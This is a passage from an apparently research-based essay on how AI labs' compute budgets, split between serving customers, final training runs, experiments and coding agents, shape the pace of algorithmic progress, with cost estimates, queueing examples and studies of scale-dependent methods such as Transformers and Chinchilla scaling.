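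Who paid for the chips makes no difference to researchers, but it matters for the economic loop, which requires that better models bring in the money. An investment by Amazon is evidence for the loop if Amazon made it because Anthropic's sales were growing. If Amazon mainly wanted to keep its data centres busy, we would learn little from the investment about whether capability pays for compute.

### Whether a shortage of compute limits sales

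Money pays for compute, but OpenAI's Sarah Friar argued in January 2026 that compute also brings in money. In the statement reported by ITPro, she said that the company's ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute", and that more compute would have led to faster adoption and more revenue. On this account, the number of chips limits sales because the company can't run the model for everyone who wants to use it.

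Friar reported OpenAI's compute as the electrical power its data centres can draw, in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing different generations of hardware. The table shows both alongside OpenAI's run rate.

| End of year | Power | Run rate | Run rate per gigawatt | H100 equivalents | Run rate per H100 equivalent |
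|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion | 103,000 | about $19,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion | 386,000 | about $16,000 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion | 1.7 million | about $12,000 |

Revenue per gigawatt barely changed, as expected from Friar's account. But newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold while its revenue run rate grew tenfold. If computing power had been the only limit on sales, revenue should have grown faster, unless a growing share of the chips was used for something other than serving paying customers.

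The steady ratio could also arise because companies buy compute to match the sales they expect. A company that expects sales to triple will order three times the capacity, and if its forecasts are good, sales and capacity will rise together. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the chips running at the end of 2025 reflected what buyers expected in 2024. Friar also had a reason to stress the shortage, since OpenAI was raising money to buy compute.

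According to Anthropic's accounts, its revenue for each dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, so its sales were not a fixed multiple of its compute spending. Anthropic attributes the rise to having bought capacity in advance, which let it meet a surge in demand without spending more on chips.

By then Anthropic was also short of chips. It told regulators that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", and the high prices it paid for short-term capacity make the claim credible. Axios reported that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still not meet demand for compute.

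The evidence fits a mixture of the two accounts. A better model can raise sales quickly if the company has spare chips or can earn more revenue from each chip. Otherwise, extra sales have to wait for new hardware. The limit is also partly a choice. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research, and it could have served more customers by using some of those chips for them instead.

### How much research compute goes to final training runs

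The largest part of research compute does not produce a released model. Denain and Wu compared what OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on research compute with what their final training runs cost. MiniMax and Z.ai had published their accounts before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
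| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

The spending totals for the Chinese companies come from their listing documents. Neither company reports the cost of its training runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the number of arithmetic operations in each run:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

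Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Multiplying by 3,600 gives the operations a chip performs in an hour, so the division gives the number of chip-hours.

A training run of 10^25 operations on H800 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, needs about 11 million chip-hours at 25 percent utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $22 million. Denain and Wu allowed utilisation to vary from about 15 to 35 percent for most training, and the price from about $1.50 to $3. Within those ranges, the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

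To account for this uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. In each repetition they used the same price and utilisation for every model, because market conditions affect all of a company's runs. If they had drawn separate values for each model, high and low errors would have cancelled out and the totals would have looked more precise than they were. They also compared spending in one period with models released a quarter later, since a company pays for most of the research before the model comes out.

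The share of compute that went to final training runs is least certain for MiniMax. About 40 percent of its estimated final training compute comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That figure is too low because the calculation removes the Hailuo training runs but still counts the experiments that led to them in the total.

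The percentages are shares of spending, and the shares of operations are probably different. Chips stand idle between experiments, and researchers stop runs to fix errors, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. If OpenAI's other research ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17.5 percent of the operations instead of 9.6 percent, which is still a small minority.

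This favours the economic loop, because it suggests that most of each extra dollar for research would not go to a bigger final training run. But the companies use experimental compute for more than the search for better algorithms, and none of them has published how much of it went to trying out new ideas.

A company that follows the leaders might need fewer experiments, since it can copy what worked by reading their papers, reverse-engineering their models or training on the models' answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for such training. If followers do need fewer experiments, they would spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, but data from three companies with such wide margins of error can't confirm or refute it. If the prediction is right, some of what a leader spends on discovery also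 helps its rivals, who can then undercut its prices.

### How customers and researchers share the chips

The larger division is between research and serving customers. The estimates differ in method, so small differences between them mean little.

| Company and period | Research's share of compute spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about two thirds | research-compute estimate against reported cost of revenue |
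| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 52 percent | Tom's Hardware, from the prospectus |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60 percent | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66 percent | Tom's Hardware, from the prospectus |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 79 percent | Epoch AI, from listing documents |
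| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95 percent | Epoch AI, from listing documents |

MiniMax and Z.ai had little revenue, so they needed few chips to serve customers. The Anthropic figures from Tom's Hardware include its own staff's use of Claude, which is inference, so research compute in the strict sense was somewhat lower.

Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, with 42 percent going to research compute, 28 percent to inference and 30 percent to staff and other costs. The estimate relied on The Information's reporting of an "optimistic" company projection. Anthropic's prospectus later showed operating costs of about $12.7 billion. If the press figure for research compute was right, research compute made up closer to a third of all costs. The 60 percent in the table is research's share of compute spending alone, so it doesn't depend on total costs.

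Commercial success can slow a company's research at first and speed it up later, because the new chips it pays for take a long time to arrive. Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips and uses half of them for customers. It then releases a better model, and customer demand doubles. If the company meets all of that demand, researchers have no chips left. If it meets half of the increase, researchers keep 25,000. Eighteen months later, the chips it ordered after the launch arrive, bringing its total to 300,000. Even if customers take two thirds of them, researchers have 100,000, twice what they started with.

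OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, so its research compute grew about threefold even if research's share of the total dropped from two thirds to a half. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

At Anthropic the share moved the other way. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, revenue rose 14-fold. The cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold, while spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. Revenue per dollar spent on serving rose from $1.14 to $6.84. Using research chips to serve customers could therefore have brought in much more revenue per dollar of chips than before, at least if customers waiting for capacity would have paid the average price.

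Anthropic nevertheless gave research a larger share. It manages all its compute as a single pool and, according to Tom's Hardware, doesn't disclose how it divides the pool. It may expect to gain more from the next model than from extra sales of the current one. Part of the explanation could also be that customers use models unevenly over the day, so experiments can run during the quiet hours.

An AI company can rent more chips to avoid choosing between customers and research. In the third quarter of 2026, short-term capacity made up about half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill, and the company expects to use more of it in the near term. This capacity costs more, so each dollar of revenue buys less compute for both customers and researchers.

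Better hardware for running models also eases the competition for chips between customers and research. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports, in figures from November 2026, that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. If customers' demand for this work had grown 2.6-fold, serving them would have taken 57 percent of its former share of the chips, and the rest of that share could have gone to research.

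Demand seems to have grown faster than that. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that a shortage was probably near, especially for agents that handle long documents and histories. It predicted that frontier models would become more expensive and that everyday users would move to smaller ones. Higher prices would bring in more money for future chips, but they would also make it more tempting to take existing chips away from research.

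The improvement in inference helps some research directly. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, uses much of its compute to run the model, as does generating training data. Testing a new pre-training design benefits less, because it depends mainly on how fast the chips can train.

### Agents as a new use of research budgets

Researchers have also begun using AI agents to write code and launch training runs. These agents belong to the core loop, but their inference runs on the same chips as the experiments that the economic loop pays for, which leaves less compute for those experiments.

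OpenAI values its staff's use of agents at the prices it charges customers. In mid-August 2026 the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. By October the figure was $2,400, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found the same pace by fitting a trend to the company's data.

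If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers who each used $2,400 worth of agent time a day, 250 days a year, the total would be $600 million, or a little over 1 percent of its $50 billion compute budget for 2026. The total would be higher if the heaviest users pulled up the average, and the actual cost would be lower because list prices include a margin. But six more monthly doublings would multiply the total by 64, to about $38 billion. Agents could go from a minor expense to competing with experiments for compute within a year, so their use can't keep doubling monthly for long without new chips or cheaper inference.

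OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute. Nobody actually had to make the trade, but the result suggests that many researchers would accept fewer experiments to keep the agents' help.

Agents and experiments are not simple substitutes, however. Cunningham and colleagues treat experimental compute and inference compute as separate inputs to research. They warn that either could become a bottleneck if it strongly complements model capabilities, that is, if better models speed up research much less when that kind of compute is scarce. One of the biggest unknowns they list is how laboratories divide research spending among people, data, experiments and inference. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and the company cautioned that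 compute availability may increasingly determine how fast those experiments can run.

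## How does more research compute shorten the time to test and scale an idea?

Extra compute shortens the time researchers wait for chips. It does much less to shorten the time they spend writing code or the months a final training run takes. A laboratory that triples its research compute may therefore test ideas three times as fast or hardly any faster, depending on which of these delays was limiting it. The gain also depends on how large a test must be before researchers can trust the result.

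### From a first test to a released model

A new method usually starts with a small test. To test a new optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each training step, a researcher might compare two small models, one trained with the new rule and one with the old. In March 2024, Forethought, a research organisation, used its own contacts to interview five current and former researchers at leading AI companies for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). They said small experiments were limited mainly by coding time, but the interviews came before today's coding agents. If an agent can now write the code in an afternoon, more small tests will be ready to run at the same time, and chips could become the limit even at this step.

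If the new rule looks promising, the researcher repeats the comparison on larger models, each of which she has to tune. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. Its best value depends on the model's size, and a bad choice can make a good method look useless. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes for every design they compared. Each trial used a twentieth of the usual amount of training text, so the eight trials together used 40 percent as much compute as one run of the usual length.

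Researchers wait for chips when they test and scale ideas. Forethought asked its interviewees to imagine that AI systems gave their companies 900 times as much research labour. Most said the main remaining constraint would be the time experiments take to run, and one said a backlog of runs was already waiting for compute.

Some methods need many chips at once, even if only briefly. ZeRO, for example, splits the data that a training run keeps in memory across many chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reports that developing ZeRO took a negligible number of operations but required hardware equivalent to about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A researcher with two chips could not have tested it at that scale, even with unlimited time.

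The new optimizer then has to work alongside other changes, and gains often shrink when researchers combine them. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute each of several changes saved compared with an LSTM, the type of language model that the Transformer replaced. The separate savings multiplied to a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a similar shortfall in small models trained with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text alone cut the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better recipes alone cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these gains would be a factor of 44, but using both cut compute by a factor of only about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year.

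Combined changes don't always gain less than the product of their individual gains. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, combined three changes in a small model and got a 3.5-fold gain, close to the 3.65-fold gain predicted by multiplication. Researchers therefore have to test combinations to learn how large the combined gain is. There are 1,024 ways to include or leave out ten candidate changes. No laboratory would try them all at a large scale, but one with more compute can try more of them.

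Finally, the optimizer has to be ready when a final training run starts. If it isn't, the researcher may have to wait for the next run, and money has not shortened that wait. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A developer with more chips could finish the same run sooner, but developers have mostly used their extra chips for larger runs.

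There is a limit to how long a run should last, because a developer that waits can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year and the computing power that a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, so the same money achieves about 4 times as much a year later. That is a continuous growth rate of about 1.4 a year. If a developer has T years until its deadline and delays the start by a short time d, it loses a fraction d / T of its training time and gains a fraction 1.4 × d in efficiency. Waiting pays if

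1.4 × d > d / T

which means that T is more than 1 / 1.4 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expected frontier runs to reach this limit around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029.

A large training run can also delay other experiments. In a Bloomberg News report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), former Google researcher Andrew Dai said a large run in 2024 led the company to pause some research projects for about three months. Some people abandoned their work as a result.

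### A queue of sixty ideas

Consider a laboratory with 60 ideas to test. Each test takes one unit of compute, and the laboratory has 10 units a day, so testing them all takes 6 days. In general, if N tests each need u units and the laboratory has C units a day, the number of days is

T = N × u / C

Tripling the compute to 30 units a day cuts the time to 2 days.

Now suppose no test can finish in less than 3 days. Training works in steps, each starting from the result of the one before. Adding chips speeds up each step only until the chips spend most of their time exchanging results. The laboratory can run all 60 tests at once, using 20 units a day for 3 days. Its other 10 units a day cannot make these tests finish sooner, but it could use them to test 30 more ideas in the same 3 days.

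Extra compute helps even less if the results of one batch of tests determine what goes into the next. If the laboratory has to run the 60 ideas in three successive batches of 20, and each batch takes at least 3 days, the work takes 9 days with either 10 or 30 units a day.

Larger tests can cancel this speedup. If the laboratory triples both its compute and the size of its best model, and tests must stay a fixed fraction of that model's size, each test needs 3 units. The queue then takes 6 days again.

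| Case | Compute per day | Compute per test | Time for 60 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 units | 1 unit | 6 days |
| Three times the compute | 30 units | 1 unit | 2 days |
| Three times the compute, and no test takes under 3 days | 30 units | 1 unit | 3 days |
| Three times the compute, and tests grow with the frontier model | 30 units | 3 units | 6 days |

Real laboratories don't test ideas in the order they arrive. Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023, gave each researcher credits to spend on chips at prices that rose and fell with demand. Researchers pooled their credits and borrowed from colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Google still has a pool for individual researchers, but Dai said that it shrinks when the company is training large models.

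Dai noticed that Gemini, Google's main AI model, couldn't tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He concluded that he would never get enough compute at Google to work on the problem, and left to found a company. Google says it has a rigorous process for giving compute to its most important priorities. The wait for an idea outside those priorities depends more on how Google allocates its chips than on how many it has.

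### When the tests have to grow too

The last row of the table is the moving-frontier problem. A laboratory that spends more on experiments also trains larger models, so the tests it needs become more expensive. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If a convincing test costs a tenth as much as the final run, the rest of the budget pays for about 90 such tests. That number is the same for a budget of $5 billion or $50 billion, as long as the proportions don't change.

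The compute used to test ideas has probably grown more slowly than the compute used to train frontier models. Barnett catalogued 36 methods used to pre-train two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each method, he added up the operations used in its inventors' published experiments. Excluding methods whose experiments used a negligible amount, the total per method grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the inventors' spending on these experiments roughly doubled each year.

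Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At these rates, the published experiments would shrink within five years to about a tenth of their former size relative to the frontier. If they were still informative, the growth of frontier models would cancel only part of the gain from extra compute. In the queue example, tests would take 5.1 days instead of 6 if their size grew 2.53-fold while compute tripled.

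But Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method. Testing a method at a larger scale often takes much more compute, and laboratories may publish those tests in later work or not at all. These larger tests may have kept up with frontier compute even though the original experiments didn't.

The problem gets worse if final runs take a growing share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that laboratories could use a growing share to keep scaling training runs fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their total compute grew more slowly. Suppose that a laboratory's research compute doubles each year, from 100 units to 200 and then 400, while its final run grows from 10 units to 50 and then 250. That leaves 90 units for experiments in the first year and 150 in each of the next two. If the compute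 needed for each test grows in proportion to the final run, the same set of tests takes five times as long in the third year as in the second.

### Advantages that grow with scale

A laboratory can rely on small tests if a method that saves half the compute in a small model also saves half in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether this was true of the methods behind a decade of progress in language models. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that algorithmic efficiency in pre-training grew 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

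One set of experiments changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or the way the model represents word order. The experiments measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. An early Transformer design and a modern one also improved at almost the same rate as compute grew, so these changes saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

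The switch from LSTMs to Transformers behaved differently. An LSTM reads text one token after another, while a Transformer processes all the tokens together. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers, and fitted the results to

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant for each design, and α measures how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. They estimated α at 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 19 percent of the Transformer's remaining loss and 14 percent of the LSTM's.

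This small difference compounds, so each time a Transformer's compute grows 10-fold, an LSTM's must grow about 24-fold to keep up. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the fitted lines to the compute levels of 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, gives a ratio of about 77.

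The other change that mattered more at scale was in how developers divided compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of the extra compute into size. Under their rule, a developer with 10 times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, which is now called Chinchilla scaling. Using a formula they derived, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling at about 1.2-fold for a run of 10^20 operations, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7-fold at 10^23. A team that compared the two rules at 10^20 operations might have missed the difference.

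The researchers then combined these gains for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule gives a 352-fold gain, and Chinchilla scaling multiplies it by 3.7, for a total of about 1,309. The methods that work equally well at all sizes add another factor of 2.6, which brings the total to 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the researchers measured each share on a logarithmic scale, where 1,309 is 88 percent of the way from 1 to 3,360. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that did the work, gives 91 percent in its summary of an earlier version, which extrapolated to 2025 compute levels.

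If this is right, some of what analysts measure as algorithmic progress happens without any new discovery. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows whenever somebody trains a larger Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of larger and larger mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same method. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows about 63 percent a year, while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says that a handful of such changes may account for much of the measured gain. The economic loop can therefore raise measured efficiency just by paying for larger final runs.

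The 2-fold figure for mixture-of-experts models comes from earlier literature, and the true gain may grow with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), also concluded that the largest advances depend on scale. They call scale-dependent methods compute-dependent, and methods that help about equally at every scale compute-independent. From published results, they estimated that the Transformer cut the compute needed 20- to 50-fold, mixture-of-experts models 7- to 11-fold, and sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, about 5- to 7-fold.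 They classed all three as compute-dependent. Their compute-independent examples included layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which represent word order, and each of these cut the compute needed about 1.7-fold.

They tested some of the methods by training models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps. A figure above 1 in the table means the method reached a given loss with less compute than the unmodified model.

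| Method | XLab's class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

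The two compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues predicted, but this only weakly supports their theory. Neither method beat the baseline at either size, the larger model was only about twice as large, and the experiments did not include the Transformer's main rival or mixture-of-experts models. Multi-query attention mainly reduces the computing resources needed to run a finished model, a benefit that a test of training efficiency doesn't measure.

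The figures for the larger model are also hard to reconcile with each other. Both compute-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, which should have given a gain of at least 1 by the researchers' definition.

The gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half as the model doubled in size. If that decline is real, a method can become less useful with scale as well as more useful. Forethought mentions a paper claiming that filtering out poor training text helps in small runs but does harm in large enough ones. A laboratory that tested only at small scale could then adopt a method that makes its final model worse.

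### How far small runs can predict large ones

None of these results shows that researchers have to run large tests, because a gain that grows with scale may still be predictable from small ones. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017. They saw the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grow from 7.9-fold to 29-fold without training anything near the size of a modern model. A laboratory could extrapolate in the same way to decide whether a larger test is worthwhile.

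Such forecasts are imprecise. The fits start at 10^16 operations, and the 2023 estimate extends them to more than a million times as much compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Transformers and Chinchilla scaling accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, so the conclusion that scale matters is much firmer than the 3,360-fold estimate.

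The exponents could also be wrong in a way the curve fit doesn't reveal, because researchers have spent years tuning large Transformers and very little time tuning large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might make LSTMs improve faster with scale, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage. Someone testing a new method faces the opposite problem, because the established method has had years of tuning and the new one has had none. Forethought argues that larger tests help, because the new method's advantage can become large enough to see despite poor tuning. If nobody had yet discovered the Transformer, a badly built one trained at 2026 scale might still beat an LSTM 100-fold, even if a well-built one would beat it 1,000-fold.

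Kaplan's rule was extrapolated from models that were small by later standards, and developers who followed it would have trained models that were too large on too little text. Later researchers attributed the error partly to the small size of the models and partly to two mistakes in the analysis, which left out some of the parameters and used the same length of warm-up, the opening phase of training, for every run. Better analysis could have fixed those two mistakes without more compute. The episode supports running some large tests as a check, but it also suggests that careful work on small models can replace some of them.

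Forethought's interviewees were also divided on how far small experiments could replace large ones. One pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2. That researcher thought a laboratory could partly avoid the problem by carefully choosing the smallest scale that still gives useful information.

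### Cheap inventions and expensive proofs

Barnett's catalogue seems to contradict the idea that the best methods need a lot of compute. Researchers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2 could have developed about half of its 36 methods, and the share is also about half for researchers limited to eight H100 chips. Nine methods needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to show that the results stayed the same.

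The amount of compute varies widely among the methods that needed experiments. The last column of the table gives each total as time on a single H100 running at its peak of about 10^15 operations per second. Real runs reach only a fraction of that speed, so they would take several times as long.

| Method | First published | Operations in the original experiments | Time on one H100 at peak speed |
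|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 11 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 7 days |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | 3.3 years |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.19 × 10^23 | 3.8 years |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | 12 years |

Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, took more compute to develop than anything else in the catalogue, but still less than a twentieth of the compute of a frontier training run in 2025. At peak speed, its experiments would have taken about 45 days on 100 chips and four and a half days on 1,000. For tests of this size, extra compute can produce a result weeks sooner if enough of the runs can happen in parallel.

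These totals are lower bounds on the compute the inventors used, because papers rarely report failed runs and early explorations. The inventors might have needed less, since a team with fewer chips would probably have stopped unpromising runs earlier. Barnett also had to leave out methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, and those may have taken far more compute to develop.

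The findings are compatible because they concern different things. Barnett measured the compute used to invent a method and first show that it worked. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much compute a method saves in a large model. Sanderson and colleagues classified methods by where their benefits are greatest, and noted that researchers may first find compute-dependent methods in small experiments.

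The Transformer shows how much less computing it can take to find an algorithm than to confirm that it works at scale. Its inventors used the equivalent of 11 hours on one modern chip, and the evidence that Sanderson and colleagues cite for its 20- to 50-fold gain comes from models trained with at most 2.3 × 10^19 operations. But nobody could be sure from those models that the gain would grow to hundreds-fold, or that a very large Transformer would train without breaking down.

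Some methods matter mainly because they make large runs possible. The Dwarkesh Podcast article argues that this has been the main contribution of improved model designs. As models and clusters grow, the numbers in a network can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become very slow. Much of model research consists of fixing these problems. A small test may never run into them, so only a larger one can show whether a fix works. In that study's small models, new designs gave only a 3.7-fold gain over six years, but the same designs may have been worth much more at the frontier.

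Chinchilla scaling took a lot of compute to discover, as well as to prove. Hoffmann and colleagues were studying how to divide very large amounts of compute, and their experiments used about 2,600 times as many operations as the Transformer experiments.

Extra research compute saves the most time between an idea's first small test and the final training run, when a promising method is waiting for larger tests and for trials in combination with other methods. It speeds up the first small test less, especially if the test takes longer to code than to run, and it doesn't necessarily bring the next final training run forward. The benefit shrinks if laboratories learn to predict large-scale results from small tests, because fewer ideas will then have to wait for larger ones.

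More compute could also help laboratories recover ideas they now discard too early. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might make small models worse but large ones better. A laboratory with spare chips might retest such a method at a larger scale. Barnett's catalogue can't show how often laboratories miss such methods, because it contains only methods that succeeded.

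## How strongly does the pace of discovery respond to research compute?

Nobody has directly measured how strongly the pace of discovery responds to research compute. The usual estimates imply that doubling a laboratory's research compute with the same staff would speed up its discovery of improvements by 40 to 60 percent. These estimates are based on an assumption and on how companies divide their budgets. The most direct attempt to fit the relationship to company data produced two opposite answers. Analysts also do not observe discovery itself, only that models get better, which happens for several reasons at once.

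### Progress as a residual

Analysts infer algorithmic progress from the improvement that extra training compute doesn't explain. Economists treat whole economies in the same way. They subtract the contribution of extra workers and machines from the growth in output, and they credit the rest, called the Solow residual, to better technology. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues write the conventional model as

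C = A × T

where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. C is capability, on a scale where it would grow in proportion to T if methods never changed. Suppose that a new model performs as well as last year's methods would have with 100 units of compute, and that its developer used 40. A is then 100 / 40, so methods have become 2.5 times as efficient. If analysts wrongly believe that the developer used 20 units, they will report a fivefold gain. Such errors are common, because many companies don't publish their training compute.

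Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, describes two ways to estimate how fast AI models become more compute-efficient. The first compares models with about the same score and tracks how the compute they needed fell over time. This can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would grow 240-million-fold a year. The second fits a statistical model to compute, capability and release dates together, so the estimate depends on that model's assumptions. Ho had worked on one that treated all companies' methods as equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist, objected that without this assumption the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

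Ho compared 2024 and 2025 work that he did with colleagues, a study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and one by Aaron Scher, then added his own best guess.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pre-training | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pre-training | 6-fold (main method) | 2 to 50 |
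| Scher, 2025 | mostly pre-training | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho, 2026 | all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, methods are 243 times as efficient after five years, while 10-fold growth makes them 100,000 times as efficient. The 10-fold figure is an informed guess because it includes post-training, and few companies publish how much compute they use for that stage. Cunningham and colleagues classify the Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate differently, as 3.5-fold for the whole of training.

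### Better data and bigger runs

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce a tenfold gain every year. At that rate, the gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, would be about a million-fold, yet their designs are fairly similar.

One explanation is better data. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really data progress, since developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a larger one, can produce very large gains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. That 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so some of the apparent gain comes from uncounted compute.

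Nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, cost $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a plausible, unmeasured split of this 600-fold saving: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data. Without the hardware, the gain is 100-fold, and data accounts for 45 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. The Dwarkesh Podcast study, which did run the experiments, also found a larger gain from data than from recipes.

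If Millidge is right, money can still speed up progress, but some of it would have to pay for experts to write examples and for models to generate text. Extra chips for testing new designs would have less effect than the measured rate of progress implies.

The other explanation is that larger training runs raise measured efficiency by themselves, because some methods gain more at scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

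C = min(A, T) × T

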